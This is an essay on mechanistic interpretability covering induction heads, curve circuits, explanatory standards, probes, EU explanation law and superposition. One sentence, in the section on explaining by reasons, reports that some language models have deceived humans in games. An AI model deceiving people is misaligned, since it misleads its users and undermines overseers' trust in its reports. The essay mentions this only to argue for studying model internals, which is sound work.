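# Explaining AI behaviour by reverse engineering trained networks

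## What reverse engineering a trained network means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, which are set by an automatic training procedure, not a programmer. Reverse engineering a trained network means using those numbers to work out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts fit together. Researchers call this field mechanistic interpretability. They have studied image classifiers, toy networks that do arithmetic, and the large language models behind chatbots. Many of them hope to make AI systems safer, and some are mainly curious about how neural networks can work at all.

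Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every number in it, feed in a picture, and recompute each multiplication that leads to the output "cat". In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that this complete description of the computation still leaves a puzzle. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines. Yet nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers and the elementary operations.

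A complete description of a network's run on one picture doesn't explain its answer. The description lists millions of products and sums without distinguishing the few that decided the answer from the many that could have been different without changing it. It also covers only that picture, so the network has to be run again to learn what happens on the next one.

Lillicrap and Kording concluded that even if a trained network can be meaningfully described, for now people understand networks best in terms of how those networks develop and learn. That is a real kind of understanding, but it leaves the cat-and-dog question open. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already posed a thought experiment in which the investigator knows a network's every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history.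 Even then, it was unclear what understanding the network would consist of. The training history does not settle which method a network learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical input–output behaviour can run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

### Weights, activations and training

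The units of a network, its neurons, sit in layers. A neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the bias b stay fixed after training. The inputs x change with each picture or sentence, which changes the neuron's output, called its activation.

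Training starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number L. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how L would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights at once in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Training repeats this update over many batches. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Nobody picks the value of any particular weight, and the rule doesn't require a neuron to have a purpose that a person could name.

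### One prompt through a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses an example short enough to follow all the way through, the text "ABABA", after which a language model can predict "B".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words; here, let each letter be one token. A learned table then supplies a list of numbers, a vector, for each token, and in many models a second vector marks its position. At each of the five positions there is now a vector. It is the start of the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that (leaving out some rescaling) the stream x at a position changes like this:

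x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The MLP, or feed-forward layer, consists of neurons like the ones above and works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, and every layer has several of them. A head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. For position i, it compares the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i by computing the score qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by another set of learned weights, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

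Two heads lead the network to predict B after "ABABA". One, in an earlier layer, always puts most of its attention weight on the previous position. At positions 2 and 4, where the token is B, it adds information about the preceding A, so the stream there now carries, roughly, "B, preceded by A". The other head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query comes from the final A and matches the keys that carry "preceded by A", which are at positions 2 and 4. Both positions hold a B, so the head copies B into the stream at position 5. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at position 5 into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, with B's the highest. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described this arrangement in 2021 and named the later head an induction head. Olsson and colleagues followed up on this work in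 2022.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. Its complete trace on a five-token prompt includes 184,320 neuron activations and 2,160 attention weights, plus the residual stream. Unlike the trace, the account with two heads fits in a paragraph, covers prompts that nobody has run, and can be wrong. For example, it implies that "CDCDC" should give D and that disabling the earlier head should spoil the prediction.

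The explanation is also incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it covers the whole process from input to output. To meet that standard, one would still have to show how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it predicts B once the head has attended to the right place.

### Software, organisms and minds

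"Reverse engineering" is a term from technology that people use loosely. Miłkowski observes in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* that thousands of software licences use it to mean recovering a program's source code, which they forbid. Chikofsky and Cross's influential 1990 definition is much wider: analysing a system to identify its components and their relations, and representing it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Miłkowski objects that almost any science of complex systems does that. He finds more substance in the idea of rebuilding the system in a new form, and cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that if you can't make it, you don't know how it works. He treats this only as a negative test, because failing to rebuild a system exposes a gap in understanding but succeeding does not guarantee that you understand it.

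Rebuilding a neural network tests an explanation of it only if the builder works from the explanation without using the original weights, because anyone can duplicate a network by copying its file.

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Dennett (1994) applied reverse engineering to minds. He described it as interpreting an existing artefact through the design considerations behind it. In his main example, reproduced in Hunt's commentary *Dennett* (2001), Raytheon wants to compete with an electronic widget made by General Electric, so its engineers buy several, run them, x-ray them and take them apart. They ask why the wires are so heavy and what the extra memory registers are for. They assume such questions have answers, because "GE did nothing in vain". Dennett held that biology is also reverse engineering, but of natural systems, and that he and nearly everyone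 in AI had long thought reverse engineering was the right way to study the mind.

But he also saw why organisms are harder to reverse engineer than widgets. Human engineers worry about side effects, so they insulate subsystems from one another and give each a single function. Evolution has no foresight, so it produces many poorly insulated designs. Most of them fail, but occasionally an interaction between parts turns out to be useful. As a result, according to the passage Hunt quotes, evolved systems tend to have parts with several functions. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's *Evolution and Modularity* illustrates this with a simple genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions by variation and selection. The algorithm could arrive at designs that do not divide into functional modules. The paper presents this as a limit on mechanistic explanation generally, because such explanation requires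 breaking a complex capacity down into simpler subtasks.

A trained network falls somewhere between the widget and the organism, but it is better suited to experiments than either. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers can readily observe and change its internal states, unlike those of a brain. Researchers can run the same prompt a thousand times, alter one activation in each run, and compare the outputs without damaging the network. They may also have the training data and the loss function, which tell them more about the network's origins than any biologist knows about an animal's ancestry.

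Interpreting a trained network is more like studying an organism than a designed machine. No designer chose the weights, so a given weight may serve no purpose, and some may be left over from the random start. There is also no specification for how the network should work, because the loss function ranks outputs without determining how the network produces them. Gradient descent, like evolution, doesn't necessarily produce parts with separate functions. It will give one neuron two unrelated functions if that lowers the loss, and at least one well-known neuron in an image classifier responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Someone who decompiles a program is recovering source code that a person wrote and could, in principle, provide for comparison, whereas a trained network never had source code for its learned behaviour.

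So the success of the whole undertaking is an empirical matter. Networks might have turned out to contain no parts worth naming.

### From hidden units to a named field

People looked inside networks long before the present field existed. In Barez and colleagues' history, Minsky and Papert worked out in 1969 which functions certain architectures could represent. In 1986 Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread concepts over many units, with individual neurons encoding interpretable features of them. In 1991 Elman used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to plot how the hidden state of a small recurrent network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. Others in the 1990s extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. After deep learning began to work in practice, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet in 2014 and found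 edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. By 2016 researchers inspecting the neurons of text models by hand had found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and others developed from 2017, made finding what a neuron responds to less dependent on luck. It uses gradient descent to change an image's pixels, rather than the network's weights, so that a chosen neuron's activation rises. The features in the resulting image are there because they raise that activation.

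Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned such findings into a programme, with three claims that they labelled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of networks. A feature corresponds to a direction in the activations of a layer, often simply to one neuron, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand too.
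- Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They called this universality.

Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Feature visualisation produced curves, and the photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves. Artificial drawings of curves activated the neurons as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As the team rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started. The team then examined the 5×5 grid of weights between an early, cruder curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, and found that the positive weights form a curve. Between detectors of opposite orientations, the weights are negative. Finally, the team carried out the informative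 form of the rebuilding test by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked. The result behaved much like the original.

This is good evidence for curve detectors, though Olah and colleagues conceded that it does not rule out the neurons also responding to some rare other stimulus, and that many smaller weights remained unexplained. Curve detectors are also easy to guess in advance, so it helps that the team found other neurons nobody had predicted. These respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and seem to help locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. The team also traced a larger circuit in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other and later join. But these few circuits are only a small part of a network, and the team's three claims did not have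 equal support. The only evidence for universality was a couple of low-level features that recurred in several vision models, and the team themselves called it anecdotal. They noted that Theodor Schwann also made three claims about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

Claims about circuits are falsifiable. If you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what happens when you edit its weights.

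Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around this work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to an output and were then the dominant method in computer vision. By 2021, several of the group had moved to Anthropic and were working on language models. That year, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, comparing the task to that of a programmer trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code.

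When reverse engineering moved to language models, it led to a dispute with researchers in natural language processing, who had been analysing the insides of such models since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop on it since 2018. Much of the new work looked familiar to them, and some complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools and ignoring years of literature. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field and worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that the older community did not read. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers believed their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into what models do. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree, since the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact, while earlier studies had characterised heads one at a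 time. But they see mostly continuity in the methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a network's internals. The word can also mean whatever the community around Olah's work produces, or all interpretability research. One popular guide from 2022 classed activation patching, a technique for copying internal activations from one run into another, as mechanistic, but classed a paper that used the technique as non-mechanistic. Barez and colleagues use the word in something close to the strictest sense, requiring research to engage with the internals and to base its causal claims on interventions. Plenty of work labelled mechanistic engages with the internals but lacks causal claims based on interventions.

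## Which behaviour is to be explained, and what standard the explanation must meet

A scientific explanation accounts for a phenomenon, such as the swing of a pendulum, not for an object as such. Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that "explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for explaining everything the brain is involved in. The question "Why is this language model good at arithmetic?" also fails to specify a phenomenon. Before anyone can look for an answer in the weights, the question must name a target behaviour, meaning something the model observably does, stated with the inputs on which it does it.

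### From a vague question to a target behaviour

Suppose that a model continues "47+38=" with "85", which is a single token in its vocabulary. The target behaviour could be that it correctly adds any two numbers from 10 to 99, which makes 8,100 prompts. But if a researcher tries only sums like 42+35, in which neither column reaches ten, an explanation without carrying will fit every result.

The researcher also needs a contrast case, because "why 85?" means different things depending on what else the answer could have been. To explain why the model completes "47+38=" with 85 rather than 86, the researcher can compare that prompt with "47+39=", which should pick out the parts of the network that handle the last digit. For 85 rather than 95, the natural comparison is "57+38=", which should pick out the parts that handle the tens digit. For 85 rather than 9, it is "47-38=", which should pick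 out the parts that distinguish a plus from a minus. The three comparisons may lead to quite different parts of the network.

Then there has to be a measure of how strongly the model favours one answer. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The softmax divides by the same total for every token, so the total cancels:

logit(85) − logit(86) = ln( P(85) / P(86) )

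A logit difference of 2 means that 85 is about 7.4 times as probable as 86. Counting correct answers is cruder, since an intervention could cut that ratio from 1,000 to 2 and the model would still get the sum right. But if an intervention lowers both scores equally, the logit difference stays the same even when the model now gives some other answer, so it is safer to report both the logit difference and the number of correct answers.

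CLIP is an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not foreseen this. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered does not explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of things and to text, and Kästner and Crook think this made the behaviour easy to explain and predict. The finding does make the mistake less surprising, but it leaves open why the writing outweighs the apple when the two disagree.

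### Three levels of answer

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the three levels of analysis that the vision researcher David Marr set out in 1982 and apply them to networks. The sum 47+38 illustrates how different the questions at each level are.

At the computational level, we ask what the model computes and why that suits the task. The answer here is addition, or something close to it if the model sometimes drops a carry. We can predict the model's outputs from this description, but it also fits a pocket calculator or a schoolchild doing addition, so it doesn't explain how the model adds.

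At the algorithmic level, the question is how the model represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to get from them to the answer. It might have memorised a table with 8,100 entries. Or it might add column by column, which takes a table for only 100 pairs of digits plus a rule for carrying. Both procedures give 85 and agree on every other two-digit sum, so the outputs on those sums can't show which one the model uses. Their outputs could differ on every three-digit sum, because the memorised table has no entries for those sums.

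The implementation level covers the matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out. It would explain why an answer takes as long as it does, or why different rounding on another chip occasionally changes the answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain behaviour at the other two levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the explanation to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode detailed enough for someone to turn into a working program.

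There may not always be an intermediate procedure to find. In 1977 Marr distinguished phenomena that yield to a systematic analysis of the task from those that arise from many processes at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, puts deep networks in the second group, along with human beings. If that were true of a network's arithmetic, every accurate account of its procedure would be about as long as a full description of the network. I see no way for philosophy to settle this in advance, and the answer could easily differ between behaviours in the same model.

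### Explaining by mechanism

Over the past few decades, philosophers of biology and neuroscience have worked out what it takes to explain something by its mechanism. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call this "explaining why by explaining how". On this account, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies the account to deep learning. Carl Craver draws a mechanism with the system's behaviour at the top and, underneath, the parts whose activities together make up that behaviour. Each part may have a mechanism of its own, and researchers stop breaking parts down when they reach whatever researchers in their field treat as unproblematic.

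Rabiza describes the mechanism of an image classifier. It starts with the trained weights and an image, runs through convolution, ReLU and pooling, and ends when the softmax outputs a probability for each class. This description is accurate, but it is equally accurate of a network with random weights that recognises nothing, because it covers only the architecture, which the programmers already knew. Kästner and Crook say explicitly that they want the structure that emerges in training, and an explanation of a target behaviour has to include that structure.

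They recommend the strategies that biologists use. Decomposition breaks the behaviour into simpler tasks, which for our sum could be reading the digits, adding the units, detecting a carry and adding the tens. Localisation assigns each task to a part of the network. If no part detects carries, the decomposition was probably wrong. This is a real risk here because we based the decomposition on how schools teach addition. Recomposition then rebuilds the system from the explanation.

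Kästner and Crook's main example is the InceptionV1 curve detectors from the previous section. The circuit runs through five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described briefly. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. Olah's team also considered a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to a few particular curved objects, and ruled it out by showing that colour and fill made no difference. The team then rebuilt the circuit by hand, which Kästner and Crook regard as a severe test because a false hypothesis would very probably have failed it.

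Strict mechanists could object that a network isn't a mechanism. Craver asks for every causally relevant part, with its structural details, but a network is an abstract specification that many different machines can run. Rabiza largely concedes this and calls such explanations "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out some structural detail. That seems right for a wrong sum or a misclassified apple, where the choice of chip rarely matters. It is less right where speed matters, as Rabiza says of image recognition in a self-driving car. He also argues that a network's purpose is to compute and that its parts have functions in that computation. This defence is weaker, because people gave a purpose only to the network as a whole. A particular neuron's function can only be its contribution to the behaviour, though the mechanist account needs nothing more.

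### Four conditions and a list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this tradition into a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level. It explains the network's output distribution, leaving aside the software around it. If a chatbot passes 47+38 to a calculator, the explanation of its answer lies mostly outside the model.
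- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities within the model. A useful rule of thumb for predicting the model's errors would not qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It goes step by step from input to output without unexplained gaps. A correlation, a general law or a statement of what a part is for doesn't do this.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

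The third condition, that an explanation have no gaps, is so strict that the two-head account of "ABABA" in the previous section would fail it. It is better to treat this condition as a matter of degree, or most of the field's best-known results would fall outside the field. The first condition also has a drawback. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that people deal with systems, and that a perfect account of one model may explain little about several models working together with tools.

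An explanation can meet the conditions and still not be good. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that each looked valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to ask which of two explanations to prefer. They propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science that they take to indicate truth.

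Several of these have simple definitions. Let E be an explanation and x the data it was built to fit. Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that E gives to those data, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. Co-explanation measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one at a time:

log [ P(x | E) / ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | E) ]

Suppose a damaged model gets two sums wrong, both of which require carrying a digit. One explanation treats the errors as independent, each with probability 1/2. It gives the pair a probability of 1/4, so its co-explanation is zero. In another explanation, a single part of the model does the carrying for both sums, and both fail if that part is broken, which has probability 1/2. This explanation gives the pair a probability of 1/2, twice the product of the separate probabilities, so its co-explanation is one bit.

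Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Simplicity can be measured in at least three ways: by the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation E of data x is hard to vary if no small change to E increases log P(x | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity.

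They then rate methods for explaining networks. Clustering a network's inputs gives a falsifiable summary but no causes. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, do well on accuracy but can be ad hoc, since some features have little effect on what the model does next and researchers can add more features without a clear reason. Circuit explanations are causal and falsifiable, but each one tends to stand alone, with few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They give the highest rating to a method that converts an explanation into a proof about the model's performance, though nobody yet knows how to scale it to much larger models.

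The list helps show what an explanation lacks, but I doubt it can settle many disputes. The virtues have no agreed weights, the three kinds of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and the case studies compare methods without deciding between the two contradictory explanations. The claim that simplicity indicates truth is also weaker for trained networks than for physics. Thompson quotes a comparison of a fixed bias towards simplicity to a broken thermometer that always reads zero. A network may well have memorised an addition table, even though column addition is the simpler hypothesis.

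### Having a concept and predicting a label

An explanation is ontologically faithful if the parts and steps it describes exist in the network and work as described. It is instrumentally adequate if it is useful for some purpose, regardless of what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be ontologically faithful. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's own, and they distinguish this from producing the same outputs. A copy of the network would meet this standard perfectly, so faithfulness is only valuable if the explanation also compresses the network. But a short explanation in terms of digits and carries implies no activations until someone specifies how digits and carries map onto them. Formal tests of faithfulness, which a later section covers, depend on that mapping.

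People often confuse the two standards when they use probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label. Suppose a probe predicts from the middle layers, with 95% accuracy, whether a sum needs a carry. This doesn't establish that the model has the concept of a carry, because the model might never compute one. If the activations contain the two final digits, a flexible enough probe can add them and work out the carry itself.

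Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which is all the probe shows. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that putting the information where it doesn't belong makes the model err in a predictable way. To test this last criterion for carrying in addition, one could copy the relevant activations from a sum with a carry into the run on 42+35, which has none. If they represent a carry, the answer should change from 77 to 87. An answer of 87 would be far better evidence than any probe accuracy, while a random wrong answer would show only that the intervention broke something.

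Even a result of 87 would show less than the everyday phrase "has the concept" suggests. A person who has the concept of carrying also uses it for prices and three-digit sums, so researchers who claim that a model has it should state which inputs they tested. The probe may still be adequate for flagging sums the model tends to get wrong.

### Is explanatory optimism more than a hope?

An explanation could be faithful even if no human can follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model relies on it and people cannot understand it even with effort and good translation. Under their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts matter little. The strong form of the principle is that everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class" is human-understandable, and the weak form is that most of it is. They think the field can succeed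 only if the weak form is true, but they say they offer no arguments for either form.

Any universal computer can simulate any other, and by analogy they suggest that any sufficiently capable explainer may be able to understand any other of its class. But simulation is easier than understanding, since a person could work through every multiplication in a network without understanding it. The analogy therefore needs an account of understanding that goes beyond carrying out the steps, and the complexity classes still need to be defined.

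The better support for thinking humans can understand trained networks is empirical. Kästner and Crook point out that biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, and that Olah's team borrowed the idea of recurring network motifs from systems biology. Recurring patterns also make a model simpler than its parameter count suggests, so nobody has to inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one. Kästner and Crook conclude that there is little reason, theoretical or empirical, to expect structure that humans fundamentally can't grasp. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the attempt is hopeless, but the evidence for optimism suffers from selection bias, because researchers publish the mechanisms they managed to understand.

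So the principle has some support for particular behaviours, but little for whole models. The strong form is also hard to refute, because any failure to understand a model might just mean that nobody has found the right concepts yet. The weak form could become testable if someone fixed a set of behaviours and measured how many of them people can predict, under new interventions, from explanations they have learned. The field can do without the principle for many purposes. For example, fixing CLIP's trouble with labels requires understanding that one behaviour, but not most of the rest of CLIP.

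### Explaining by reasons

Zerilli thinks it is usually a mistake to ask for the mechanism when judging whether an automated decision is justified. A town council that bans tall buildings could explain the ban by publishing scans of its members' brains from the days before the vote, or by stating that the members wanted to protect local recreation areas and believed the ban was necessary to do so. Only the second explanation helps a citizen decide whether the ban was reasonable. We accept such explanations from judges and officials even though nobody knows the mechanism of their decisions. Zerilli argues that we should, at least initially, hold machines in the same positions to the same standard.

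By his standard, an explanation must be brief, typically by citing something that plays the role of beliefs and desires, and must let people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. He follows Dennett in holding that treating a system as a rational agent is justified where it helps predict behaviour, and he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. For a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the "beliefs" would be learned generalisations, such as that older offenders with very serious offences are high-risk. A few such generalisations can predict much of a system's behaviour. One risk tool used 137 variables, yet researchers could predict its ratings from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

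The case for this view is strongest when the reason for a model's output is obviously bad. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns that the classifier labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow behind it needs no circuit diagram to reject the classification.

One of Zerilli's examples shows a problem with the approach. Suppose a model rates risk by age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and a simplified explanation cites race. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, though he still finds it valuable if it predicts the ratings. But a prisoner who wants to challenge the rating needs to know whether the model used race or used age and criminal history, because the two faults call for different evidence and remedies. An explanation can predict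 ordinary cases well without showing which the model used. Finding out requires varying race while holding age and criminal history fixed, which is already a causal experiment, although it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

Networks also differ from humans in ways that weaken the comparison. We don't ask councillors for brain scans partly because nobody could interpret them, whereas researchers can experiment on a network. Zerilli assumes that supervised learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, and therefore that they state their reasons in good faith. That may be true of the risk classifiers he discusses, but not of language models, some of which have deceived humans in games, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note.

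Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are necessary when the short one predicts badly, when a system malfunctions, or when a correlation makes no sense to us. In effect, he judges explanations by their purpose, and the mechanists agree with him on this more than one might expect. Kästner and Crook define opacity relative to what a particular person wants to know. Rabiza suggests detailed explanations for developers and simplified ones for users. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." An explanation that is good enough for roughly steering a model can be useless for a safety guarantee.

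An explanation's purpose can determine how much detail it needs, but an audience's satisfaction doesn't show that the explanation achieved that purpose. Craver, whom Thompson quotes, warns that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding."

### What European law asks for

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description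 of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

A complete mechanism would therefore not meet the ruling's standard on its own, for much the same reason as the formula. Nor would a short, plausible story that did not describe what the company actually did with the data. The ruling thus combines Zerilli's brevity with at least some of the mechanists' concern for what really happened. A mechanism could help a company show that its short explanation is true, though a simple scoring formula would not need to be reverse engineered.

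Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a separate right to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Most of this concerns the organisation, including whether an official followed the system's score automatically or weighed it against other evidence, and no circuit in the network contains that information. A mechanism alone therefore wouldn't satisfy Article 86 either, although it might help explain the score.

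It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the earlier date applies to the uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, so its formal date appears to remain August 2026, but it may have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

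The case that mechanisms matter legally is stronger under Article 14, on human oversight. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can properly understand its capacities and limitations and can intervene. Kästner and Crook consider a detailed understanding of the trained network crucial for this, because nobody can test every input, and a weapons scanner with CLIP's weakness could pass its tests and fail at the airport. But the Article doesn't mention mechanisms, and a later section covers whether examining the network's internals helps overseers more than methods that take less effort.

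The table gives the standard that seems appropriate to each purpose.

| Purpose | What the explanation must achieve | Does it need a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Name real parts and their causal roles, and survive attempts to refute it on new inputs and interventions | Yes |
| Debugging | Identify a change that removes the fault and leaves other behaviour intact | Often a partial one, limited to the fault |
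| Prediction | Forecast outputs on inputs that played no part in building it | No, though one may help on unfamiliar inputs |
| Assurance | Rule out specified failures over a stated range of inputs, to a stated precision, for the whole system in use | Where testing can't cover the range, probably, alongside tests of the system |
| Justification to an affected person | Be short, intelligible and true of the procedure actually applied, so that the person can contest the decision | No, but one can serve as evidence |

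## Choosing the parts: neurons, directions or learned features

Anyone who proposes a mechanism assigns jobs to parts, so they must first decide what counts as a part. Suppose one neuron in the model that adds 47 and 38 is active whenever a sum needs a carry, and also whenever the text is in French. Describing it as a carry detector would lead to false predictions about French prompts, and ablating it (e.g. by setting its output to zero) would damage the model's French as well as its arithmetic. Treating a whole layer as the part avoids that mistake, but "layer 9 does the adding" explains very little about how the model adds.

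Neurons seem a sensible size in between, and the architecture gives a reason to start with them. The ReLU acts on each neuron's sum separately, so it matters which numbers end up in which neuron. The residual stream has no such units. Apart from some details of rescaling, one could rotate every vector in the stream, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get the same outputs. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry in the stream to mean anything.

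### Cats, cars and superposition

For several years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts too. Their standard example was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron just happened to end up with both. The problem looked worse in language models. In 2023 Anthropic reported a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

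The leading explanation was superposition. A network with more features to represent than neurons can give each feature its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, and let the directions overlap so that each neuron takes part in several patterns. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with a circuit in which a car detector fed into neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They thought the combination of dog neurons stored the car feature and that later layers could recover it.

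Superposition is one hypothesis about why we observe polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways polysemanticity could arise. In the simplest, two features lie at right angles to each other, so they don't interfere, but both are at an angle to the two neurons that represent them. Each neuron then responds to both features.

### Five features in two neurons

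Take two neurons and five features, and give each feature a direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next. If feature i has strength xᵢ and its direction is the unit vector dᵢ, the two neurons together hold the sum

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + x₄d₄ + x₅d₅

A later layer can read feature j by computing the dot product dⱼ · h. When one feature is active at strength 1, each reading is the cosine of the angle between that feature and the one being read. The table gives the readings for three inputs.

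| Feature | Direction | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, its neighbours 2 and 5 each have a reading of 0.31, although they are absent. A threshold removes these false readings. If the later layer subtracts 0.35 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only feature 1 remains. When neighbours 1 and 2 are both active, the same step leaves only those two.

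Features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, do not. Each cancels most of the other and reads 0.19, so the threshold erases both, while the absent feature 2 between them reads 0.62 and survives. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of activating "dog" and "heart" together, which may look like "apple". A better way of reading the features wouldn't help, because d₁ + d₃ equals 0.62 · d₂, so the two neurons hold the same numbers as they would for a weak feature 2.

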